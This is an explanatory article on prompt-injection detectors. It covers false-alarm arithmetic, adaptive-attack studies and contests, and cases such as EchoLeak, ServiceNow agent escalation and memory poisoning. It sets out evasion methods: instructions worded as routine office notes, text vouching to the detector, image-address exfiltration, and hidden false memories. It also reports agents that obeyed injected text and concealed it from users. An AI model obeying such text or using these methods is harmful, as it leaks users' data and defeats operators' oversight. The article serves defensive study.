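When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the classifier labels most documents correctly. In an archive of 1,000,000 documents with 100 malicious ones, a classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Under 1% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share *b* of documents is malicious, the classifier catches a share *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

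*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For half the alarms in this archive to be real, the classifier could flag only 95 harmless documents, or about one in 10,500. Shire and Kim calculated that if one input in 1,000 were an attack, 7% of their DeBERTa detector's alarms would be real, despite its F1 of 0.988. A score from a test set that is half attacks does not reflect this effect. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors at the low false-positive rates that operators would need.

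The same classifier is more useful if an alarm only triggers a second check. According to Kale and Vishwanath, a check by a large language model takes around a second. At that rate, checking documents one at a time would take more than 11 days for the whole archive, but less than three hours for the 10,094 flagged documents. The second check can remove false alarms, but it never receives the five malicious documents that the classifier missed.

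### When the assistant reads more than its guard

Internet Explorer's filter missed some scripts because the browser could decode text that the filter could not. A small classifier in front of a large assistant can miss injections for a similar reason, since the assistant may be able to decode text that the classifier cannot.

Part of the difference is length. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard process at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words of English, while some assistants accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. The application must either truncate a long document, leaving the rest unchecked, or score it in segments, which prevents the classifier from considering the document as a whole. According to Microsoft's documentation, *Prompt Shields*, the service accepted at most 10,000 characters of document text per request during its preview period and returned an error for anything longer.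 *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models, including ones from Meta and IBM, could miss attacks in very long inputs that they had caught in short ones, even though the assistants still understood them.

The classifier may also be less able to interpret text than the assistant it protects. Protect AI's detector handles only English, while many assistants work in dozens of languages. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 ranks attacks less accurately in other languages than in English. Model Armor doesn't decode text in common encodings, and it checks each prompt without the earlier conversation, which the assistant may have access to.

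A guard as capable as the assistant would close much of this gap, but it could take as much compute to run as the assistant. A probe avoids part of the problem with little extra compute because it uses the assistant's processing of the full input, but Kale and Vishwanath did not test it against attackers who know about the probe and adapt their text to it.

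## What happens when attackers adapt to the classifier

Fixed tests don't measure how well a detector holds up against an attacker who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, published at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models against such attackers. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

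### How the researchers tested the defences

The 12 defences were of four kinds:

- Three changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Three retrained the model to resist attacks.
- Four were detectors: Protect AI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two, Data Sentinel and MELON, ran a hidden test that the attacker supposedly didn't know about.

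The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. The researchers used automated search against the detectors. They attacked several other defences with reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model by rewarding success.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had worked. The researchers did not tell them which defence, if any, was in place.

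The researchers tested the detectors and MELON on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, none of them from banking. Each scenario combines a user's request with an attacker's goal, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out that goal. The search had up to 800 tries per scenario, and its success rate is the share of scenarios in which it found an attack that worked.

The researchers left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. They expected these defences to block attacks by design in most of the chosen scenarios, but noted that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, so they had some stake in the comparison.

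### Results for the detectors

These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
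| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Prompt Guard made little difference to either the user or the attacker. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it in place. Liu found that PIGuard also flags many harmless AgentDojo outputs, so some of its resistance probably came from blocking a lot of text, whether harmful or not. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of the detectors' resistance would remain at a practical false-positive rate.

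The result for Protect AI excludes some scenarios in which the attacker wanted to steal data, because the detector had wrongly flagged that data as an attack and removed it, which made the theft impossible.

The detectors slowed the search down. The median successful search took 13 tries without a defence and between 21 and 46 with a detector. The extra tries are little work for an automated attacker.

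The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of detector. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a defence and with Prompt Guard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the unprotected agent would have got a perfect score on a test using only that attack.

Together, the contestants did better than the search. The contest and the automated tests shared 29 scenarios, each with its own combination of task, defence and model. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

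The share of submissions that succeeded was much lower. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked against MELON. In a different task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with Prompt Guard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). Prompt Guard is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who found an attack that worked probably submitted many shorter versions of it. Success rates per submission are therefore a poor measure of a detector's strength.

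### Defences that depend on a hidden test

MELON looks for actions the user didn't ask for. It runs the agent's model once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the material the agent retrieved. If the model tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it must have come from the material, because the second run did not include the user's request.

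With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios even though the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. By chance, it had found texts that took effect only in the real run. When the attacker knew the full design, the success rate rose to 95%, so secrecy had given some protection.

Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text as an injection. Its developers reported almost no misses, even against attacks they had adapted to it, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. Their successful text redefined the user's task in a way that still let the model repeat the key.

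The developers of a defence may therefore run an adaptive test and still miss a weakness that a more determined attacker would find. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests can never prove a defence robust. They can only show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

### Why an ordinary business note can be an attack

Many of the texts that passed the detectors read like routine office messages, with the attacker's goal presented as a step in a company procedure or a request from a meeting's organiser. They had no line telling the model to ignore its instructions, and the requested actions often looked harmless. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot flag such texts, especially out of context, without producing many more false positives.

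Suppose a calendar entry asks staff to record every change of date in a shared file. This could be a real company policy, or an outsider could have invented it to make an assistant alter the file. The words are the same in both cases, so a classifier that reads only the entry cannot tell them apart. It would also need information about who wrote the entry, whether the policy exists and what the user asked the assistant to do. Script gadgets defeated Chrome's XSS Auditor in a similar way.

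In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how far detectors depend on suspicious wording by testing Protect AI's detector and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on instructions appended to emails and tables. Some of the instructions changed the form of the model's answer, such as its language, without adding anything harmful. Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of these, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%.

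Biswas also compared how detectors scored the same instructions alone and inside documents. Protect AI's detector gave the harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so the drop was caused by the ordinary text around the instruction. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions close to zero in both positions. An indirect injection always arrives inside other content, so a detector that gives lower scores in that setting is poorly suited to detecting it.

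Biswas emphasises that the detectors classified the attacks they missed as harmless with near certainty. This is largely because his thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any text that passed had to have a very low score. But the low thresholds also left operators little room to catch more attacks by lowering them further. Even at these settings, Protect AI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless documents.

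Biswas tested whether the injections worked by running them on two small models, and about two in five did. The attacks that Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

### How much help the attacker had

The automated attacker had advantages that a stranger emailing a company would usually lack. After each attempt, it received the detector's confidence score and verdict as well as the agent's output, and it could try again hundreds of times if necessary. A 90% success rate under these conditions does not mean that 90% of malicious emails would get past the same detector.

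Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence worked, not how much effort it took to break. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows a system's design and has plenty of computing power. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

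This is the right standard for a security boundary. For a layer, the attacker's costs matter, and the objection deserves a closer look.

The large budget matters little, because most successful searches needed only tens of tries and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The detector's score may also be easy to obtain, since anyone can download Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard or PIGuard and test a text in private, as with Internet Explorer 8's filter. The contestants succeeded without seeing any scores, although they could watch the agent at work.

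Attackers may not need much expertise either. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that AI coding assistants could read a defence's code, work out its assumptions and write attacks suited to it. These attacks raised success rates against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence by up to 50–60%.

Attackers find it harder to do without feedback from the whole system. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) compared attacking models that could see their earlier tries and the replies with attacking models that could not. Both had up to 15 tries. Those with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it in none. The study tested language models rather than detectors, but the result suggests that an attacker who sends a document to a company and hears nothing back is much weaker than the attacker in the 90% tests.

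An attacker could practise on a close enough copy of a company's system. Jain and colleagues reused the texts from 62 successful contests, and the texts worked in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against other models. An outsider who doesn't know which model, detector and threshold the company uses may therefore have to guess, at least until the behaviour of the company's assistant reveals something.

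The adaptive results are even less informative about casual attackers, who copy a known text and send it widely. The fixed attack in the table is closer to what they do. PIGuard reduced its success rate from 30% to zero and Protect AI's detector halved it, while Prompt Guard and Model Armor made little difference. The attack used a single standard text, so the ranking might change with another. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence, because they are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated attacks.

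### Other adaptive tests of detectors

An earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions with an attacker who had even greater advantages, including full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence. It tested eight defences on 100 cases in which an agent reads outside content. The attacker succeeded in more than half the cases against every defence.

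Protect AI's detector, one of the eight defences, caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against one agent and 10% against the other. The agents used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are much weaker than current commercial ones. The study did not measure how often the defences flagged harmless text.

Adapted attacks can also evade detectors that read a model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues trained a probe on the layer of a small model where attacks were easiest to detect. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless inputs, the probe caught every ordinary attack in the test. An attacker with full access to the model then adapted the attacks to lower the probe's score while still making the model comply. The probe caught 48% of the adapted attacks.

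The same change hardly affected Protect AI's detector, which caught 62.5% of the attacks before it and 60% after. An operator who used both would still have caught many of the attacks that evaded the probe. Wen and colleagues recommend their probe as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a defence on its own.

Biswas found a similar difference between detectors when testing about 210 malicious inputs with an added passage that addressed the detector directly and vouched for the content. The passage raised the miss rate of a language model acting as a judge from 71% to 81%. But it lowered the miss rates of the dedicated classifiers, from 56% to 4% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 68% to 19% for Protect AI's detector.

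If an attacker has prepared for only one detector, a second one with different weaknesses can still catch the attack. This helps less if the attacker knows about both. Zhan and colleagues adapted each attack text to the agent and its detector together, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails.

One defence appears to have survived an adaptive test. *RedVisor* (2026) describes a model that explains its reasoning about a possible injection before it answers. When the developers adapted attacks to make it report no injection, its detection became less accurate, but the attack success rate rose only from 3% to 5%. They suggest that the changes needed to evade detection made the injected instructions less effective. This trade-off is plausible and would help any detector. But the attacks aimed only to change the detector's verdict, so they were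 weaker than those in the other studies, which also aimed to make the model obey. The developers were also testing their own defence, as Data Sentinel's developers had done.

### How well models resist without a detector

When a detector misses an attack, the model it protects may still refuse to follow the injected instruction. Recent models almost always resist the attacks in older test sets, but results from adaptive tests are less reassuring. Jain and colleagues presented one such test at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, in which attacking models face defending models in 21 scenarios. Each "battle" is a series of up to 15 tries. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had teams of AI agents attack seven models in 100 scenarios.

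| Study | Unit of success | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Battles | 0–1% | 8–17%, within 15 tries |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Tasks | 0.5–4% | 31–95%, within 64 tries |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios | not reported | 34–99%, within 320 tries |

Each range runs from the most resistant model in the study to the least resistant. The studies can't be compared directly because they used different tasks, attackers and numbers of tries. But in both studies that reported results for the first attempt, attackers succeeded far more often when they could keep trying.

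The attacker's goal also affected the results. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted to influence the agent's answer, but in 8% of tasks where the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application. A hidden line in a CV that asks for a favourable summary is an attack of the first kind.

Attacks by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how much depends on the attacker's ability. When older Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, they failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. A defence that passes an adaptive test today may therefore fail when attackers get access to a better model.

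The attacks only tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which made them less suspicious than attempts to steal data. The researchers also switched off the filters outside the Gemini models for the main tests. In a smaller test, they left Google's external defences on and used a weaker model to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash. It succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The researchers did not repeat this test without the external defences, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the filters and how much from the model.

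### Checking the output for a known secret

It can be much easier for a filter to look for something specific in the output than for malicious intent in the input. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including an access token, in a model's standing instructions. An attacking model then tried to extract them through conversation, which is direct prompt injection. It sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve the next ten.

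Some defences relied on the model to protect the secrets, for example by following security rules or treating the user's text as data. All of these eventually failed, the last in round 277. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier failed in round 39. In a short test of 25 rounds, none of these defences had completely failed.

The defence that worked was a check in ordinary program code that compared each reply with the standing instructions and blocked any reply that repeated part of them. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

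Suppose one of the secrets is the door code 7291. The output check only has to search the reply for those four digits. The attacker may have posed as an auditor or asked for help with some code, but the check doesn't process the conversation, so the story has no effect on it. An input filter has to recognise every wording that might lead the model to reveal the code, and nobody can list them all. The output check needs only a short list of forbidden strings, and it can search for them without interpreting the reply.

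The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers detected leaks in much the same way as the filter did, by looking for exact matches. If the model had spelt a secret backwards or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the test would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Chrome's XSS Auditor, which also matched text, had the same weakness. The number of attacks is also uncertain, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each but gives the total as 15,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends its product.

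The study offers some support for combining imperfect defences. When the researchers combined every defence except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. The highest score was 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so these attacks obtained only fragments of the instructions or the assistant's name. Each of these defences had failed in fewer than 3,000 attacks when used alone.

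An output check works only if the defender can list in advance what must not get out. That is possible for a password but much harder for a mailbox, where almost any sentence might be confidential. Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler defence of keeping passwords and access tokens out of the prompt and letting a separate program use them, so the model has none to reveal.

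## Stored instructions in mailboxes and company records

Attackers can store injected instructions in mailboxes and support tickets, as well as in folders of CVs. Researchers have studied such attacks in a public contest and on commercial products. In 2026, Microsoft documented businesses trying to plant text in the memories of other people's assistants.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

Microsoft ran the LLMail-Inject contest from December 2024 to February 2025 and began a second round in March. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper presenting the dataset, reports 839 participants and 461,640 submissions across both rounds.

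The contest simulated an email program with an assistant that could read a user's mail and act on it, for instance by sending a message. Contestants played an outsider who could send the user an email. They solved a level if the email got past the defence and made the assistant take a particular action the user had not requested.

In two of the four scenarios, the assistant always received the attacker's email. In the other two, it received only the emails that a search returned, so the attacker also had to write an email the search would find. The scenarios also differed in how many other emails the assistant read at the same time and in whether the attacker had to get data out of the mailbox.

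Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists five defences:

- Prompt Shields, Microsoft's text classifier
- TaskTracker, a classifier that reads a model's hidden states for signs that outside text has changed its task
- a large language model acting as a judge
- Spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model keep it apart from the user's request, and does not try to detect attacks
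- all of these together

Each combination of scenario, defence and model was a separate level. With two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, that made 40 levels. Contestants knew which defence they faced.

The winner, who worked alone, solved 36 of the 40 levels, as did a team from the security company Trend Micro. The next two prizewinners solved 35 each. Each defence guarded eight levels, so the winner and the Trend Micro team, who missed only four levels each, must have beaten every defence, including the combination, on at least half of its levels. They also solved at least 16 of the 20 levels in which the search had to find the email, so the search was not a great obstacle to the best contestants.

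The attackers behind these results were skilled and could keep trying. In the first round, 224 teams made 370,724 submissions, an average of about 1,650 per team.

Contestants could not read the assistant's replies, unlike those in the study by Nasr and colleagues, who could watch the agent at work. The winner would have liked to see the replies, and said that a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first". An attacker can do this easily when the target uses a commercial assistant that anyone can subscribe to. The Trend Micro team credited its early lead to its experience developing injection detectors, but another prizewinner said that the contest required little prior knowledge.

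For the second round, Microsoft reused two of the scenarios and strengthened the defences. It updated Prompt Shields and TaskTracker, and added a blocklist designed to catch the successful emails from the first round and paraphrases of them. An email provider could build a similar blocklist from attacks it discovers in stored mail. Blocklists depend on new attacks resembling old ones, and Microsoft invited contestants to think of new strategies.

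The contest was a demonstration in an artificial mailbox. The next case involved a product that companies were already using.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can send an email to someone who does. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at Aim Security used such an email to extract data from Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

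To get Copilot to retrieve the email, the researchers made it long and covered many everyday office subjects, such as staff leave, so that it would match many questions. When an employee asked about one of these subjects, the instructions in the email led the model to put sensitive information into the address of an image. The employee's browser automatically requested the image, and the request sent the information to the researchers' server.

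Four safeguards should have prevented this:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classifiers for injected instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. |
| A filter that removed outside links and images | The filter recognised one way of writing them and missed another. |
| A Content Security Policy that limited where images could come from | The policy permitted a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. |
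| References to the sources of each answer | The email included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied. |

The classifiers faced the same difficulty as the detectors in the adaptive tests, where many successful attacks resembled routine office messages. Ravia adds that developers have too few examples of real attacks to train a classifier on the many subjects, tones and languages an attacker might use. He considers detecting such an email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

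Some of the later failures had already occurred on websites. The link filter, like other blocklists, could only stop patterns on its list, and Weichselbaum and colleagues had warned nine years earlier about policies that permit whole domains.

The safeguards made the attack harder. After the researchers got past the classifiers and the link filter, their attack still required the victim to click a link. Images removed the need for a click, but the Content Security Policy blocked them. The researchers' first way around the policy worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, so they kept looking and found one that required no action from the victim.

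They could solve these problems one at a time. Four safeguards protect much less well against someone who can test each one separately than against someone who must guess a way past all four at once.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Like MySpace's fix after the Samy worm, a server-side fix could protect every user at once, including those who already had a malicious email in their mailbox.

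Ravia does not say which steps Microsoft closed. When Microsoft described its defences against indirect injection in July, it listed both Prompt Shields and fixed rules that block known data-theft methods. Such a rule can stop the theft even if no classifier recognises the email as malicious.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The same paper notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The subtitle of the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, and the attack was a demonstration by researchers.

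### ServiceNow's Now Assist agents

An attacker can also be an insider with few permissions. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT requests and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can read and change the records. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, set up a test in which a user with few permissions obtained a confidential record through an administrator's agents. The account published by AppOmni describes these steps:

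1. The user, who could create tickets but not read other people's, wrote a ticket with instructions in its description.
2. An administrator started a task in which an agent read the ticket. The agent's normal job was to categorise and summarise such tickets.
3. The agent followed the instructions in the description. They called for changes to records, so the system found a second agent with the tools to make them.
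4. The second agent copied confidential text from another ticket into the user's own ticket.
5. The user opened the ticket and read the text.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the task, so the user's text took effect with the administrator's permissions. The second agent provided more powerful tools. In other tests, Costello made agents give an ordinary user the administrator role and email the contents of records outside the company.

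ServiceNow's default settings allowed the agents to cooperate. When a company made several agents available through the same chat interface, the software put them on one team and let them discover each other. Administrators might not realise that an agent that only summarised tickets could call one that edited them.

The attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. Costello gives no success rate, so his result does not show how often the protection would fail.

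ServiceNow told Costello that the agents' behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Costello also said that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings.

Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability and fixed its service, but ServiceNow left companies to choose safer settings. This suggests that ServiceNow did not regard its injection protection as a boundary between users with different permissions.

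Costello's main advice was to have people approve an agent's more powerful actions and to put agents with different jobs on separate teams. AppOmni also had a commercial interest, and on 19 November 2025 it announced a product to detect and block prompt injection in Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025). The attack was a demonstration that used accounts and tickets Costello had created for it.

### Poisoned memory

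A malicious instruction in an email or ticket can influence an assistant only when the assistant retrieves it. If the assistant copies the instruction into its memory, the instruction can affect later conversations even after someone deletes the original.

Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant promotional text in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 genuine businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One example involved a security vendor.

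The companies put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Suppose a cookware shop adds such a button to its blog. When a reader clicks it, the reader's assistant opens with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the shop as a trusted source. If the reader asks weeks later which pan to buy, the assistant may favour the shop without the reader knowing why. The text arrives in a link, as in reflected XSS, but the assistant then stores it.

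Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The prompts were easy to recognise because they openly asked the assistant to remember something. Companies that wanted publicity had little reason to disguise their requests, so a search that finds their prompts may miss those of a more careful attacker.

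Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a more careful attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They studied personal agents that read a user's email, sometimes while the user is away, and keep notes between conversations. They counted an attack as successful only if one email made the agent save a false memory, the agent's reply did not reveal this to the user, and the memory affected the agent's behaviour in a later session.

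The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues report that it remained effective against defences that inspect the agent's input.

The attacker in this study could send only one email and received no feedback from the victim's agent, a condition under which the attacking models tested by Jain and colleagues had always failed. Zhang and colleagues overcame this by training a model in advance to write the emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent. The attacker did not need to know which model the victim used or what was already in the agent's memory. But all the test agents handled email in much the same way, so a company with an unusual system might be harder to attack.

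A saved instruction does harm only if the agent later acts on it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately in 288 cases. In one example, an agent reads an imported note containing an instruction to name the attacker's firm as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, and the researchers remove the note. In a new session, a user asks for a routine summary, and the agent names the attacker's firm instead of the one in the company's record.

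The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model. When an agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the combination. These rates exclude cases in which the agent never saved the rule, and the researchers made saving more likely by explicitly asking the agent to adopt a working convention in the first session. The rates therefore show how often agents follow a rule once it is in memory, not how often a malicious note would lead to harm.

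In 56% of the later tasks, averaged across the four combinations, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and behaved normally. The user would have received a complete expense summary with the wrong recipient. A monitor that looks for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would not have flagged these cases.

Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, tested six defences on nine open-source models against documents whose instructions entered the agent's memory and took effect in a later session. With four of the six defences, the attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence.

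Criminals have also shown an interest in indirect injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) relays a report by the security company Proofpoint that sellers were advertising tools for it from about $150 a month. The advertisements are evidence of a market, but they don't show that the tools work or that buyers have poisoned any AI system's memory.

### What storage changes for the attacker

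An attacker can take time to test a text until it works and then send it once. The text can stay in a mailbox for months without further effort from the attacker.

Waiting also has a disadvantage for the attacker, who does not know when an assistant will read the text, or which model and classifier the company will be using by then. The text may also never match anyone's question, which is why the EchoLeak researchers covered so many subjects.

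An agent may trust an injected instruction more because of where it is stored. A stranger's email appears among search results from the company's own mailbox. An ordinary user's ticket becomes a company record that an administrator's agent has been told to process. If an outsider's instruction is saved in the agent's memory, the agent may even treat it as the user's own preference.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between supplying information and setting rules. A supplier may be entitled to tell a company its new address, but not to decide how the company's agent handles future payments. If the agent saves the address and a payment instruction from the supplier in the same list of facts, it loses that distinction.

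Microsoft warns that an assistant that remembers a website as authoritative may also give extra weight to comments posted there. A company that plants a promotional memory in its customers' assistants could therefore make those assistants more vulnerable to strangers who post on its site.

### What storage changes for the defender

A company can scan stored text again after updating its classifier, whereas a browser could catch a reflected script only as the page loaded.

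A general scan of old records will probably produce many false alarms, but a search for a known attack is much more precise. When one employee finds a malicious email, the company can search every mailbox for copies and close variants, much as Microsoft's second-round blocklist checked for earlier winning entries.

Microsoft offers its business customers searches for promotional memory prompts. These check email and Teams messages from up to the past 30 days for links that lead to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". An instruction planted in an assistant's memory may last much longer. Microsoft also advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise.

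Finding and deleting a stored instruction does not undo its earlier effects. Suppose an applicant's CV with a hidden instruction arrives in March. In April, an assistant reads it and writes in its memory that this applicant is the strongest candidate. In June, the employer's new classifier flags the CV and someone deletes it. The note remains in memory, and a classifier would probably pass it because it contains no instruction. To remove the note, the employer needs a record of which sessions read the CV and what the assistant saved from each.

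Stored text often comes with information about its author, such as the sender of an email or the creator of a ticket. This information can help a detector when the wording alone is harmless.

Ravia proposes a detector that checks who wrote the text directing the model and whose data that text causes it to use. He argues that the clearest warning sign in EchoLeak was an outsider's email that directed the model to internal data. He calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few permissions using a more powerful one to reach protected files. Aim developed a commercial safeguard based on this idea, so its researchers had an interest in promoting the approach, and Ravia gives no detection or false-positive rates for it.

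A test based on who wrote the text works only if the text stays labelled with its author. A summary of ten emails may not show which sentence came from which sender, and a memory entry may have no author at all. The recorded sender is also misleading if an attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

Tracing an attack afterwards requires that someone notice it and that the right logs exist. In EchoLeak, Copilot left the malicious email out of its references, so the employee had no reason to look for it. ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, left even less evidence for the victim's company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that hidden instructions in an email made the agent search a Gmail inbox for private data and send it to an outside address. The request carrying the data came from the service's own servers,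 so it might not appear in the user's browser history or the company's security software logs.

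## Classifiers as one layer in commercial AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents combine classifiers with model training, checks on the agent's actions and requests for the user's approval, because they don't expect a classifier to stop every injected instruction. Some report that very few attacks get past these combined defences.

### The case for detection

Boris Cherny of Anthropic made one of the strongest claims for this approach in July 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes him calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet". According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny added that when Anthropic combined the model with probes and a check on the agent's actions, "the success rate for prompt injection attacks drops to ~0". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded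 in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test.

In this view, no single layer has to be perfect. A well-trained model ignores most injected instructions, and a classifier catches some of the rest. A check on the agent's actions can still prevent a theft if the model follows an injected instruction. Real attackers also work under worse conditions than researchers do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

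### How the companies combine their defences

Suppose an employer asks an agent to summarise a folder of CVs, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to email the other applicants' addresses to a stranger. Anthropic's products have three chances to stop this:

1. The model may ignore the instruction because of its training.
2. When the agent opens the CV, a probe checks it for injected instructions before the model acts on it.
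3. If the model tries to send the email anyway, a second classifier can block the action.

Anthropic calls the combination of the last two steps auto mode. It is the default in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and customers can also use it in products that control the Chrome browser. One classifier inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. Anthropic says an attack would therefore have to defeat both "independently".

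Google announced similar layers for the AI agent in Chrome in December 2025. The Hacker News (2025) describes the main one, the User Alignment Critic, as a second model that evaluates the agent's actions in isolation from malicious prompts. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the proposed action and can veto it. For example, a user might ask the agent to buy a frying pan, and a review on the shop's page might contain an instruction to buy a gift card for someone else. The critic compares the proposed gift card purchase with the user's request but never receives the review, so the review's wording can't directly affect its decision.

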